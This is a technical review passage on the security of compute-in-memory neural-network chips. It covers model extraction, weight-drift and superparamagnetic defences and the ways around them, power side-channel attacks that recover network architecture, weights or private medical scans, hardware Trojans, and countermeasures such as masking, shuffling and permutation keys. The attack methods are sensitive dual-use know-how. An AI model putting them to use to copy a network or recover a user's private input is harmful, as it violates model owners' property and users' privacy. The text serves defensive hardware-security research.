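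Sorrentino and colleagues cite a 2024 study of model extraction from magnetic-memory CIM, presented at the chip-design conference ICCAD. In a University of Illinois doctoral dissertation, *Energy-efficient Resistive In-memory Computing Architectures*, Roy (2024) showed that analog noise does not make non-volatile CIM naturally robust to model extraction. Roy was also concerned about privacy, because an attacker with the extracted parameters can reconstruct private training data.

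In the dissertation, Roy found that analog imperfections before the ADC limit how accurately such an array can compute, and that a greater contrast between the cells' conductances helps only up to a point. Two correction techniques improved the signal-to-noise-and-distortion ratio by 2.7 to 6 decibels in a 22 nm prototype with magnetic memory. A 6-decibel improvement cuts the error power to a quarter. If that error is random, a thief needs only a quarter as many repetitions to average it out, so making the chip more accurate for its owner also makes its model easier to extract.

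### Weights that fade with use

Noise does not limit the number of useful answers, so Yang, Liu and colleagues proposed a way to limit it in *Security of neuromorphic computing* (2016). Their defence relies on the small shift in resistance that each read causes, which they call the obsolescence effect. Designers usually try to suppress this shift, but the defence makes it large enough that the network soon fails unless an authorised party keeps restoring the weights.

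The longer version of the work, from 2019, models the shift with a formula that descends from Hewlett-Packard's early memristor model:

G = 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ / √(32 − 15·v·t)

Here G is the conductance in siemens, v the read voltage and t the total time in seconds for which the cell has received it. A fresh cell's conductance is 62 µS. It rises to 85 µS after one second at 1 V and to about 250 µS after two seconds, so the change accelerates. Voltage and time enter the formula only as a product, so 0.5 V for two seconds has the same effect as 1 V for one. The constants are rough. The device parameters Yang and colleagues list imply a starting conductance of about 89 µS and a slower drift.

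The damage comes from uneven drift, which occurs because a row that receives many strong inputs changes faster than one that receives few. If all conductances rose by the same percentage, the largest output would usually stay the largest and the label would not change. In the two-row example, a 10% rise in row 1 alone would lower the voltage ratio at which column A gives the largest output from 1.5 to about 1.36, and inputs between the two ratios would get the wrong label.

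In the protocol, a drone starts with an untrained chip and requests training samples from a base station. The base station checks the drone's identity, opens a secure session and sends the encrypted samples. The drone decrypts them, trains its chip and uses the network for a set number of inputs, N. By then the weights have drifted too far, so the drone repeats the procedure. Yang and colleagues assume that this retraining stops when someone captures the drone, so the thief gets only the answers that remain before the network fails.

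They simulated the defence on four classification tasks, with networks of two hidden layers and 64 neurons in each.

| Dataset | Training samples | Test samples | Inputs | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image (image segmentation) | 1,500 | 810 | 19 | 7 |
| Faults (defects in steel plates) | 1,500 | 441 | 27 | 7 |
| Digit (small handwritten digits) | 500 | 300 | 64 | 10 |
| MNIST (larger handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 10,000 | 784 | 10 |

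A basic version of the design lost accuracy steadily, which gave the thief many partly correct answers. A revised version held its accuracy at first and then lost it quickly. On Digit, its error rate stayed below 20% for the first 100 inputs and rose above 70% between the 100th and 200th. The basic version took most of the 500-input test to go from under 20% to 60%. Over the first 50 inputs, the revised version's average error rate rose by less than five percentage points on every dataset except MNIST. It rose faster on MNIST, probably because the first layer is much larger.

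To test the defence, the team gave the thief the original training inputs and the best-performing type of substitute. The substitute's accuracy rose at first, then fell as wrong answers entered its training data. On Digit it peaked at 85.4% with the basic design and 78.5% with the revised one. Yang and colleagues call these peaks theoretical maxima because the thief would not know when to stop. The revised design lowers the peak by only about seven percentage points, and a substitute with 78.5% accuracy may still be useful.

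A thief could also work out roughly when to stop. Repeating the first few inputs from time to time would use a few queries, but it would show whether the answers had changed. If the inputs are digits or photographs, the thief can see when the labels become obviously wrong. Having several copies of the product would help even more. If each chip gives 100 good answers before it fails, nine chips provide the 900 pairs used in the MNIST experiment.

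### The price of keeping the chip accurate

The legitimate user's chip needs recalibration throughout the life of the product. Yang and colleagues estimate the effort this takes from the total change in the weights as a fraction of their original total, Σ|w − w′| / Σ|w|. The revised design changes the weights by nearly the same total as the basic one, so they conclude that its sharper decline requires no extra calibration effort. This comparison is little guide to the absolute effort, which depends on how often the chip has to restore its weights.

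With the Digit figures, a camera that produces 30 images a second would use up 100 inputs in little more than three seconds, so the drone would retrain its chip about 26,000 times a day. Cells that survive a million writes would last about 39 days, even if each retraining wrote every cell only once. *Aging-aware Lifetime Enhancement for Memristor-based Neuromorphic Computing* reports that memristors take only a limited number of reliable writes, after which their working range shifts and the network's accuracy drops sharply. Its combination of adapted training and weight mapping extended the lifetime of crossbars by up to 11 times, but even that would give the chip in this imaginary drone little more than a year.

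A designer could choose a slower drift and recalibrate less often, but a thief could then get more correct answers from a captured chip. The resistance range also affects this tradeoff. In the MNIST simulations, raising the upper limit from 300 to 700 kΩ, with the lower limit at 1 kΩ, cut the listed number of input-output pairs from 523 to 231 but raised the memristors' power use from 0.70 to 1.13 watts.

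By the published formula, 100 inputs raise a cell's conductance from 62 to 85 µS only if each applies about 0.5 V for 20 milliseconds. With one-microsecond pulses, the same change would take two million inputs. Zou and colleagues explain that Yang and colleagues speed up the drift with higher voltages. Real memristors respond to voltage much more steeply than this simple formula predicts, so a designer could probably avoid such long pulses. The pulses would still use energy to damage the weights, and the chip would then use more energy to repair them.

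A more awkward problem with training on the device is that sending the finished weights and programming them by write-verify would take about 700 times less data. The MNIST training images take up about 39 megabytes at one byte per pixel, while the simulated network has fewer than 55,000 weights, or 55 kilobytes at one byte each. Sending the weights would also be safer, since the training data may be worth more than the network, and the protocol decrypts those data on a drone that an enemy might capture. The drone also has to carry the credentials that identify it to the base station. If the thief can extract or use them, recalibration will continue until someone reports the loss.

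### Slowing the decay

Yang and colleagues did consider a thief who knows about the defence. They tried four ways of ordering the inputs:

- in random order
- class by class
- with each input as different as possible from the last
- with each input from the class that received the lowest score in the previous answer

Feeding in inputs one class at a time wore the chip out fastest, because similar inputs keep stressing the same rows. They also considered a thief who tries to correct wrong labels at random. If 10 of 100 labels are wrong and the thief changes 10 at random, the chance of hitting exactly five of the wrong ones is 0.06%. They concluded that the defence still works against a thief who knows how it operates.

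However, all four strategies use inputs at full strength. Rangarajan, Patnaik and colleagues (2022) state in *SCRAMBLE*, a paper on a different protected memristor design, that later work showed the defence to be inadequate against scaled inputs and temperature changes. Several of them also developed SCANet, a competing defence, but both objections follow from how the devices work.

If the thief halves every input voltage, the cells in the published model drift half as much per query. In a network that uses ReLU and adds no constants between layers, all the outputs also halve and the winning class stays the same, so the thief gets twice as many correct labels for the same drift. The gain could be larger in a real memristor, where drift falls more steeply with voltage. Noise reduces the gain, because half the signal needs four times as many readings for the same precision. In the simple model,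 those four readings cause twice the drift of one full-strength reading. Scaling therefore helps more with collecting labels, which tolerate some noise, than with measuring precise currents.

Chip designers can restrict this attack by fixing the read voltage. A bit-serial chip, which feeds in binary digits one at a time, already does so. The thief's only remaining option is to choose inputs with few ones. The number 128, for instance, needs one pulse in eight cycles, whereas 127 needs seven.

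Temperature is harder for the designer to control, because the thief can put the whole chip in a freezer. Cold generally slows the atomic movement that makes resistive cells drift, though it may also change the conductances and disturb the answers. Tisha and Guin list thermal attacks, which can aim to change how memory behaves, among the recognised threats to non-volatile memory. The designer could add a sensor that shuts down the chip outside a permitted temperature range, but the thief might disable the sensor or stay just within the range.

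One-row queries would be even more efficient if the chip exposed raw layer outputs. Each query applies voltage to a single row, so a thief could read an entire layer while stressing each cell only once. Reading the first layer of the 64-input Digit network would take 64 queries, few enough that the revised design would still work well. Yang and colleagues did not test one-row queries with raw layer outputs.

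Zou and colleagues note that they studied the defence only in analog cells, and that cells with a few widely spaced levels may drift a long way before a stored value changes. They also stress that the defence cannot stop an authorised user, who receives recalibrations and can collect any number of input-output pairs. That is a serious limitation for consumer products, because anyone can become an authorised user by buying one. A military drone fits the defence's assumptions far better, because its owner and a thief are clearly different people. Shuffling the weights under a secret key can hinder replication of a locked chip, but it has the same weakness once the chip is unlocked and answering correctly.

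### Superparamagnetic cells

*SCANet* (Rajasekharan, Rangarajan and colleagues, 2023) replaces read-induced drift with a process that continues whether or not anyone uses the chip. Its cells are magnetic tunnel junctions, which have two magnetic layers separated by a thin insulator. Resistance is low when the layers are magnetized in the same direction and high when they are magnetized in opposite directions. In ordinary magnetic memory, a large energy barrier keeps the layers in place for years. A superparamagnetic junction has such a small barrier that heat alone flips it back and forth between the two states at random.

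The standard formula for the average time between flips is τ = τ₀·e^(E/kT), where τ₀ is about a nanosecond, E is the energy barrier and kT is the thermal energy. A cell holds its state for billions of years on average if the barrier is 60 times the thermal energy, but for only about half a second if it is 20 times. Designers can therefore choose almost any lifetime with a modest change to the barrier. *Energy-efficient stochastic computing with superparamagnetic tunnel junctions* (2019) describes such cells as within reach of manufacturers and notes work on embedded magnetic memory with retention times of seconds to milliseconds.

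Lowering the input voltage does not preserve the weights, because the cells switch even without a query. Rajasekharan and colleagues describe the switching as "robust and uncontrollable" and report that their cells are significantly more secure than earlier memristor solutions. They also studied how the number of layers and neurons affects the sharpness of the decline, and applied the design to object detection.

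Current affects the flipping, so "uncontrollable" is too strong. *Neural-like computing with populations of superparamagnetic basis functions* (2016) measured real junctions and found that they responded to currents within roughly 50 µA of zero. This gives a thief little help, because the direction of the current favours one state whatever bit the cell originally held. Cooling is more promising. With a barrier of 20 times the thermal energy at 27 °C, the formula gives a lifetime of half a second. At −23 °C, the same barrier is 24 times the thermal energy and the lifetime is about 26 seconds. The thief would have to cool the chip before the refreshing stops. Heat shortens the lifetime, so the owner would have to refresh the cells about 17 times as often at 77 °C as at 27 °C.

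Refreshing uses a lot of power even at room temperature. Cells that flip every half second on average would be about 1% wrong after five milliseconds, so keeping the error near that level would take 200 refreshes a second. Rajasekharan and colleagues reduce the power by mixing superparamagnetic and ordinary junctions, which lets the designer balance the time between updates against power use. Zou and colleagues explain that only the most significant weights go into the unstable cells. The ordinary junctions keep the rest after power-off, so a thief who can read the cells may recover most of the network and need to retrain only what is missing.

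The decay also limits the time available for queries, whereas memristor drift limits their number. A chip that answers in ten microseconds could give 500 nearly correct answers in the five milliseconds after its last refresh, more than Yang and colleagues' revised design gives on Digit. The limit doesn't apply to authorised users or to a thief who keeps the refresh running.

Each refresh also needs a correct copy of the significant weights. The thief can try to steal that copy if it is stored in the same device, while keeping it on a remote server means the product needs an almost constant connection. SCANet therefore gives up part of the main advantage of non-volatile memory, and its owner has to protect a second copy of the weights, much as the owner of an SRAM chip does.

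## What power measurements reveal about the stored network

A chip that outputs only its final label does not output each layer's sums, but computing them still draws current from the power supply. A thief can put a small resistor in the supply line and use an oscilloscope to record the voltage across it several times per nanosecond. Engineers call this record a power trace. An electromagnetic probe held close to the chip picks up a similar signal without touching the circuit.

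Attackers use power traces to try to recover the network's architecture, its weights, or the input that the chip is processing, such as a medical scan. The architecture and weights belong to the network's owner. Recovering an input harms the user's privacy but does not copy the network, and a chip can leak its inputs badly while its weights stay secret. Nearly all published attacks on CIM hardware are simulations, and the best-known measurement on a fabricated analog chip recovered inputs.

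### Why power use depends on the data

A crossbar cell uses power V²·G, the voltage squared times the conductance. In the two-row crossbar described earlier, 0.2 V on row 1 alone drives cells of 50 and 10 µS, which together use 0.04 × 60 = 2.4 µW. A thief who measures 2.4 µW and knows the voltage can calculate that the conductances in row 1 add up to 60 µS. With 0.1 V on row 2 alone, the crossbar uses 1 µW, so the conductances in row 2 add up to 100 µS.

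These totals do not give the individual weights. Row 1 would use the same power if both its cells held 30 µS. If the two columns form a differential pair, swapping them changes row 1's weight from +40 to −40 µS but does not change the power. In a crossbar with 128 columns, each total covers 128 cells, so the thief needs a signal that separates the columns.

The ADCs may supply that signal, because several columns usually share one ADC, which converts their currents one after another. A SAR ADC finds the output number one bit at a time. At each step it switches a capacitor to a reference voltage, and the energy this takes depends on the bits it has already found. The energy used by a conversion therefore depends on the output number.

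Digital circuits leak information through their power use because they use much of their energy when bits flip between 0 and 1. Attackers often estimate this energy from a number's Hamming weight, the count of ones in its binary form. The numbers 7 (0111) and 8 (1000) are consecutive, but their Hamming weights are 3 and 1.

### Recovering the architecture

In *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) simulated an attack that recovers a network's complete layout. They modelled a 28 nm RRAM chip with tiles of 128 × 128 cells and loaded it with LeNet, a small image classifier that filled 23 tiles.

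Their attacker doesn't know the network but does know the hardware, including the tile size and the type and number of ADCs. The attacker chooses the inputs and waits for each to finish before sending the next, so that different images don't overlap in the traces. The attacker has a separate power trace for every tile but no access to individual cells.

The attacker first groups the tiles by start time. Tiles that start together belong to the same layer, and the order of the groups gives the order of the layers. A layer's running time shows its type, because a fully connected layer does one matrix product per image, while a convolutional layer does one for every position of its sliding filters. The attacker can count these products because each new input bit causes a brief, recognisable power surge in the array.

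The number of outputs in a layer can be calculated from the number of ADC conversions. Each tile has 64 column pairs and four ADCs, so in a full tile every ADC makes 16 conversions per input bit. In the first fully connected layer, three tiles side by side showed 16 conversions per ADC and a fourth showed 12, for a total of 60. Each output needs two column pairs, one for the high digits of its weights and one for the low digits, so each round of conversions by four ADCs covers two outputs. The layer therefore has 120 outputs.

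The table applies the same arithmetic to the whole network. The conversions are totals for one row of tiles.

| Layer | Matrix products per image | Tiles | Conversions per ADC | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 784 | 1 | 3 | 6 channels |
| Convolutional 2 | 100 | 2 | 8 | 16 channels |
| Fully connected 1 | 1 | 16 | 60 | 120 |
| Fully connected 2 | 1 | 3 | 42 | 84 |
| Fully connected 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

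The attacker can then work out the filter sizes. The first layer's 784 products correspond to a 28 × 28 output, which a 5 × 5 filter produces from a 32 × 32 image. The second layer takes six channels and occupies two tiles. Among square filters, only 5 × 5 (150 rows) and 6 × 6 (216 rows) would need exactly two. To choose between them, the attacker compares the average power of the partly filled tile with that of the full one. This estimate is rough, but it always gave the right answer in the simulation because there were so few candidates.

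The attacker can also find the pooling step, which shrinks an image between layers and runs outside the crossbars. The second layer's 100 products and 5 × 5 filter imply a 14 × 14 input, half the width of the first layer's output. This halving and a delay before the second layer starts suggest 2 × 2 pooling between the layers.

The most demanding assumption is that the attacker can record a separate trace from each tile. Wang and colleagues suggest using an electromagnetic probe, which can resolve details smaller than a millimetre, and point to a prototype whose tiles measure 0.5 × 0.5 mm. Alternatively, an attacker could etch away the chip's protective layer and probe each tile's power line. Wang and colleagues tried neither method on a real chip. A single trace for the whole chip would probably still show the layers running in turn, but the ADC activity of tiles in the same layer would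 overlap.

Noise is less of a problem. At ten billion samples a second, counting the conversions worked with noise of up to 2 mW. At 3 mW it failed for the fully connected layers, which run only once per image, so there is only one chance to find the right moment. At 500 million samples a second, it worked for every layer only when there was no noise. An attacker who controls the inputs could probably tolerate more noise by repeating one image many times and averaging the traces.

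The result contains no weights and does not identify the nonlinear functions between layers. It would be most useful in a replication attack. It would be less useful if the maker used a well-known public architecture, because the thief could then try the likely candidates.

*SCARE* (Ensan, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) simulated an earlier attack that tried to identify logic functions in RRAM arrays that compute with AND, OR and NOR gates. A gate with more inputs draws more current, and at the best moment to measure, one extra input to an OR gate changed the current by at least 5 µA. Manufacturing variation makes it harder to tell, say, seven inputs from eight, so the attacker needs statistics from simulations or test chips. With the structure known, identifying the function a + bc took 64% fewer input patterns than trying them all.

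### Recovering weights from digital adders

To get the weights, a thief has to separate the power used by one weight from that used by thousands of others. *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this in a digital design with SRAM cells. Each unit holds 256 four-bit weights. The cells multiply the weights by one-bit inputs, and a branching set of adders, called an adder tree, sums the products without an ADC.

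The attacker switches on one input at a time, so that only one weight reaches the adders. The power then depends on the number of ones in that weight's binary form, called its Hamming weight. K-means clustering sorts the power traces into five groups, one for each possible count from zero to four. This already identifies the values 0 (0000) and 15 (1111), because each is the only value in its group.

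To tell the other values apart, the attacker switches on an unknown weight together with a known one. The group with a single one contains 1, 2, 4 and 8. Adding 15 to these gives 16, 17, 19 and 23, which have one, two, three and four ones in binary, so the Hamming weight of the sum identifies the unknown value. Once the attacker has found a weight of 1, adding it to 7, 11, 13 and 14 separates the group with three ones in the same way. The six values with two ones take at least two additions, because adding any one known weight to them gives at most four different Hamming weights.

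The attack recovered 100% of the weights, but from noise-free simulated power traces of a small 40 nm circuit. Mir and colleagues expect it to survive noise because the groups are so distinct. The size of a real chip may be a bigger obstacle. The published design they based their circuit on has 64 such units, each with its own adder tree. If one input drives all the units at once, an attacker who measures the whole array's power gets a total for 64 weights, and the five groups overlap.

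Encrypting an SRAM chip's stored copy of the weights would not stop this attack, because the adders need the real values.

### A Trojan that isolates one cell

An attacker can get around the problem of separating the weights on an analog chip by altering the hardware in advance. *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2023) assumes that someone in the supply chain, such as a foundry or a rogue engineer, adds a small circuit to the design, and that an accomplice later buys the finished product and activates the circuit.

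The added circuit can divert a column's current before it reaches the ADC. An input image with a particular pixel pattern triggers the circuit and leaves only one ADC working. The accomplice then sends an image that drives a single row, so the working ADC receives current from a single cell. In this design, the ADC turns the current into a series of spikes, which come faster when the current is larger. The accomplice calculates which frequencies the power trace contains and compares them with a library of reference traces to find the weight. The accomplice then sends the trigger image again to switch the ADCs back on, and repeats the process with other ADCs and rows to cover the whole network.

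Wu and colleagues tested this in circuit simulations of a 65 nm process with manufacturing variation and background noise. The victim was a handwritten-digit classifier with 41,000 weights and about 93% accuracy. They report recovering over 90% of the weights whatever the memory technology, but their detailed results show that recovery also depended on ADC resolution. With a ferroelectric device, the attack recovered only 64.1% of the weights at a low resolution and 97.1% with two more bits. With one type of resistive device, the same change raised the share from 94.4% to 97.8%. Most of the missed weights were small and produced too little current for the ADC to detect. With a 5-bit ADC, the copied network's accuracy was within 2.65% of the original's for all four devices tested.

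An ADC with only four or eight steps would hide most of the weights, but it would also restrict the chip to small workloads. Finding the Trojan might be a better defence. The Trojan takes up less than 0.5% of the chip's area, and Wu and colleagues argue that it could evade tools that check only the circuit description, because a foundry can add it later. But they calculate that a trigger pattern of 50 to 75 bits would be matched by accident about once in 1,000 random test inputs. At that rate, a maker who tried 10,000 inputs would set off the Trojan about ten times, and a sudden loss of most ADCs should be easy to notice.

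### Which part of an unmodified chip leaks

Wu and colleagues think stealing weights without the Trojan is probably harder. Sapui and Tahoori (2024), in *Power Side-Channel Analysis and Mitigation for Neural Network Accelerators*, examined where an unmodified memristor chip leaks information. They simulated a million power traces, including measurement noise and the effect of the power-supply wiring.

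Their main method was correlation power analysis. The attacker guesses a secret value, predicts how power use would vary across many inputs if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with the measured traces. With enough traces, the correct guess matches better than the others. Leakage appeared within 7,000 traces for the ADCs and 8,000 for the complete circuit, but did not appear in a million traces for the crossbar alone.

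A chip that processes 10,000 inputs a second would produce 8,000 traces in less than a second, so collecting them is easy. But these counts are the number of traces needed to detect the stored data, and rebuilding an entire network would take more work. Sapui and Tahoori also warn that a higher ratio between the cells' resistance states makes the chip more reliable but easier to attack.

Their result for the crossbar seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' attack, which uses the array's power to find filter sizes, but that attack needs much less detail. It can estimate how many rows are in use from an average over thousands of cells, while correlation analysis has to detect differences in the data themselves.

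Attackers can also extract weights by analysing the faint light that circuits emit. Mir and colleagues cite a 2022 attack in which Read and colleagues did this on non-volatile CIM with 99% accuracy, though the method requires partly opening the package. Sorrentino and colleagues describe MERCURY, an automated power attack that works remotely on an off-the-shelf NVIDIA accelerator. This shows that measuring power doesn't always require physical access, although the accelerator isn't a CIM chip.

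### Recovering the user's input

An attacker can recover private inputs more easily than weights, because images reach the first layer in a regular order. In *PowerGAN*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) simulated an RRAM chip that marks tumours in brain scans. The first layer's filters slide over the scan, and the chip computes one matrix product at each position, so each segment of the power trace corresponds to a location in the scan.

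The simulated chip takes in each 8-bit pixel one binary digit at a time. For every position, the attacker multiplies the power reading for each digit by that digit's value (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128) and adds the results. Without noise, these totals form a picture of a recognisable brain. Power readings from the array give a more detailed picture than those from the ADCs, because the ADC readings combine many conversions.

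To cope with noise, the team used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another classifies them as real or generated. They trained it on 3,143 scans and the matching power data. It produced recognisable scans even when the noise was 20% of the maximum signal, enough to hide the brain's structure in the raw data. But a GAN fills gaps with patterns learned from its training data, and at high noise levels some reconstructions lost folds of the brain or gained new ones. A spy would probably learn roughly where a tumour was but could not trust every detail.

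In January 2026, Sorrentino and colleagues were still calling for tests of such leaks on real hardware. In *Late Breaking Results*, Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026) describe their attack as the first measured power attack on a fabricated analog CIM circuit. The circuit, made in a 28 nm process, has 256 rows and 32 columns of six-bit weights. It stores the weights in SRAM and adds up the products as voltages on capacitors.

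The team put a 10-ohm resistor in each of two supply lines and recorded 25 billion samples a second while the circuit ran the first layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, on an MRI scan. They used the highest peak in each input step to estimate how many products were nonzero. They then combined the eight steps for each position, much as in the simulated attack, without a GAN or any training images.

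The reconstructed scan showed the main structures of the original. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, it reached 0.71 with the 0.9 V supply and 0.68 with the 0.45 V supply. Even with exact knowledge of the active inputs at each step, the reconstruction would have scored only 0.92, because each value covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels and blurs the picture. These scores are for one scan, so they don't reliably show how well the attack would work on others. In a finished product, other circuits might share the supply and add noise.

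The experiment showed that an analog array can leak its inputs through ordinary supply pins, with the package intact. It did not attempt to recover weights, so it doesn't show that a thief can copy a network from a memristor chip's power use. A similar attack on the weights is conceivable, because the 0.9 V supply drives only products equal to +1, and their number depends on both the weights and the inputs. An attacker who chose the inputs could try to infer the weights from that number.

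### Dummy work, balanced circuits and random power

Wang and colleagues suggest hiding the architecture by scrambling the tiles' start times, adding dummy inputs and making every ADC run as long as it would in a full tile. The last measure would increase the conversions each ADC makes in LeNet's first layer from three per input bit to 16. Designers could also fill unused columns with dummy conductances, unless the network already occupies every column. Sapui and Tahoori say that such measures roughly double latency and power use.

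Their own defence adds a second comparator to each ADC and swaps its inputs, so that one part of the circuit charges while its counterpart discharges and the total power stays more even. In simulation, the protected design showed no leak in a million traces. It used 50.25% more power than the original, compared with 100% more for duplicating the whole circuit. The extra area does not grow with the network, because many columns share each ADC. The defence makes the values harder to read, but the ADCs' running time still depends on the number of columns in use, so hiding the architecture would also require dummy conversions.

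Masking a chip's power use with a random load is easier than making it constant. In *ARMOR-IMC*, Chowdhury, Zand and Salehi (2026) simulated a handwritten-digit classifier in magnetic memory and found that its average power ranged from 4.60 to 4.68 W depending on the digit. Moving weights to different parts of the array, which they did mainly to avoid faulty cells, did not reduce this variation. Adding a load that brought every input to the same total power removed over 96% of the variation, but the chip would have to know in advance how much power each input needs. They therefore prefer a random load of 0.2 to 0.4 W, which changes with every input and adds about 6.5% to the power use.

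They did not test the random load against a correlation attack, and averaging would probably defeat it. A random load in that range has a standard deviation of about 0.058 W. If a thief repeats one input 100 times, the uncertainty in the average falls to about 0.006 W, far below the 0.07 W gap between the digits with the highest and lowest power. The defence should protect private inputs better, because a spy can't usually make the user submit the same scan 100 times, but the GAN attack shows that noise in a single recording may not be enough to hide the input.

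### Splitting values into random shares

Masking changes the computation so that the power use of each part no longer depends on the real data. *A Secure Digital In-Memory Compute (IMC) Macro* (Ashok, Maji and colleagues, 2024) describes a masked chip built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in a 14 nm process. The chip splits each bit into three shares. The real bit is 1 if an odd number of the shares are 1, so a 1 might become 1-0-0, 0-0-1 or 1-1-1. No part of the circuit handles all three shares of a value, so no part's power use should reveal the bit.

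Masking normally needs a constant supply of fresh random bits, which is impractical when a memory array does so many operations at once. *Secure Digital In-Memory Compute for Machine Learning Applications* (Ashok, 2024) describes an MIT design that avoids this by multiplying bits with XNOR gates, which output 1 when both inputs match, instead of the AND gates that digital CIM usually uses. Unlike a masked AND gate, a masked XNOR gate needs no new random bits, and it takes up the space of six simple gates rather than 48. The chip has to convert data to a different format, but this has a negligible effect on the network's accuracy.

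MIT News' *This tiny chip can safeguard user data while enabling efficient computing* reports that the team then stole information from an unprotected chip with about 5,000 samples, but failed in millions of attempts on the protected one. Ashok and colleagues measured under conditions unusually favourable to the attacker, and expect the protection to last much longer in normal use. The weights also stay encrypted in external memory until the chip needs them, and the chip generates the key itself.

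The energy efficiency of the chip's computing circuit fell from 90.2 to 6.94 trillion operations per second per watt with one-bit inputs, a factor of 13, and from 14.4 to 0.89 with eight-bit inputs, a factor of 16. The number of operations per square millimetre fell by a factor of about six with one-bit inputs. In Ashok and colleagues' comparison, the energy efficiency of two protected accelerators with conventional memory fell by factors of only 1.76 and 5.48. MIT News says the chip would make a device "slightly more expensive and less energy-efficient". A device also uses energy for its screen, radio and processor, so its total energy use would rise by much less than a factor of 13.

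### Shuffling and a counter that always moves

In *Make it Darker*, Mir, El Arrassi and colleagues at TU Delft (2026) looked for lower-overhead protection for binary networks, whose weights and inputs are all +1 or −1. They started with a digital SRAM design that reads the products one by one and counts those equal to +1. An ordinary counter's power use reveals a lot about these products, because the counter changes only when a product is +1. The number of bits that flip also varies. Going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) flips three bits, while going from 4 to 5 (101) flips one.

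The new counter uses Gray code, a way of writing numbers in which each step flips one bit. It also changes when it receives a zero, counting alternately up and down, so pairs of zeros cancel out. If the number of zeros is odd, the circuit subtracts one at the end. A scrambler changes the order in which the counter receives products from eight memory banks, so the attacker cannot tell which product belongs to which moment in the trace.

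The team measured this on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire for tests, rather than on a fabricated CIM chip. The attack succeeded after 4,500 traces on the unprotected version but still failed with a million on the protected one. In a 40 nm design, the protection added 37% to the area of these circuits and 51.2% to their power use. Masking them would have added 470% and 683%. The protected network lost 0.48% in accuracy, which an extra decoder could restore.

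Mir and colleagues also calculate that the same scrambled order has only a 3.55 × 10⁻¹⁵ chance of recurring, and conclude that correlation attacks would need an impossible number of traces. This is probably too optimistic, because an attacker who targets one product doesn't need the whole order to recur. That product has a one-in-eight chance of occurring at a given moment, which by the same rule multiplies the number of traces needed by 64. If shuffling were the only protection, the attack would need about 290,000 traces. The measured resistance to a million traces is better evidence of protection, and the new counter probably contributes to that resistance.

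*Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2026) compares two further defences for SRAM designs with multi-bit weights. Its "Balanced Obfuscated-path" design takes less area and runs faster, while its "Glitch Aware" design resists advanced attacks better.

| Defence | Tested on | Traces for a successful attack without it | Traces withstood | Cost in power or energy |
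|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled comparators (Sapui and Tahoori) | Simulated memristor CIM | 8,000 | 1 million | 50.25% more |
| Random power (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Simulated magnetic CIM | No attack run | No attack run | 6.5% more |
| Three shares (Ashok and colleagues) | Fabricated digital SRAM chip | About 5,000 | Over 1 million | 13 times as much per operation |
| Shuffling and Gray code (Mir and colleagues) | FPGA version of a digital SRAM design | 4,500 | 1 million | 51.2% more |

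The two defences with measured results are for digital circuits, and neither transfers directly to a memristor crossbar. A crossbar adds currents all at once, so there is no sequence of products to shuffle, and it cannot combine shares by checking whether the number of ones is odd. A designer could instead split each weight into two random parts that add up to it and store them in separate columns. Mir and colleagues mention a similar way of masking weights in their 2024 paper. But if the parts never change, they produce the same pattern of power use every time, so a thief can still average and analyse it. Changing them means rewriting the memristors, which takes energy and gradually wears them out.

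## Permuting rows and columns under a secret key

Permutation obfuscation stores the rows or columns of a weight matrix in a secret order, which serves as the key. A circuit rearranges the inputs or outputs to match. The weight values are unchanged, so the crossbar can compute without decrypting them. A thief can read every cell correctly and still not know which input goes with which row.

### How a permuted crossbar gives the right answer

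In the two-row crossbar described earlier, row 1 holds 50 and 10 µS, row 2 holds 20 and 80 µS, and inputs of 0.2 V and 0.1 V produce 12 and 10 µA. If the maker swaps the two rows, a thief who applies the same inputs gets 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 9 µA from column A and 0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 = 17 µA from column B. The key holder swaps the inputs too, so each voltage is applied to its original weights and the currents are again 12 and 10 µA.

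The same thing works for a matrix of any size. Let W be the weight matrix, with one row for each input, and let x be the list of inputs, so that the outputs are Wᵀx. (The raised T turns rows into columns.) A permutation matrix P contains a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying by it changes the order of a list. The chip stores PW instead of W and receives Px instead of x:

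(PW)ᵀ(Px) = WᵀPᵀPx = Wᵀx

P and Pᵀ cancel because Pᵀ moves every entry back to where it started, so in theory the key holder loses no accuracy. On a physical chip, the currents may change slightly because the voltage lost in the wires depends on a row's position.

Permuting the columns changes the order of the outputs. In the example, swapping the columns gives outputs of 10 and 12 µA, and the chip has to swap these outputs back before the next layer uses them.

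Permuting rows and columns protects the network only if the thief cannot match one layer's outputs to the next layer's inputs. The order of neurons within a hidden layer is arbitrary, so if the maker reorders the columns of one layer and the rows of the next in the same way, the thief can connect column 1 to row 1, column 2 to row 2 and so on, and the stolen network will work perfectly. Using separate secret orders for the columns and the rows that follow them therefore creates only one secret between the two layers, because the thief needs to learn only which column connects to which row.

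### Shuffling a layer's input channels

DualSecure permutes a layer's input channels and also fits the weights to one chip's ADC errors. Huang and colleagues do the permuting with an SRAM array placed in front of the RRAM array that holds the weights. Each column of the SRAM array contains a single 1. The previous layer's outputs arrive on the rows, and each column passes on the one value that its 1 selects, so the array multiplies by a permutation matrix just as a crossbar multiplies by weights. The SRAM loses the key when the power goes off.

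Since each output is a single bit, the shuffle array doesn't need ADCs. In the simulated design it takes 1.4 nanoseconds, while the weight array takes 146, so several weight arrays can share one shuffle array with little delay. But SRAM cells are much larger than RRAM cells, and a 128 × 128 shuffle array takes up 23% more area than a weight array of the same dimensions, even including the weight array's ADCs. Shuffling every layer of a network with 2-bit weights would add about 50% to the chip's area.

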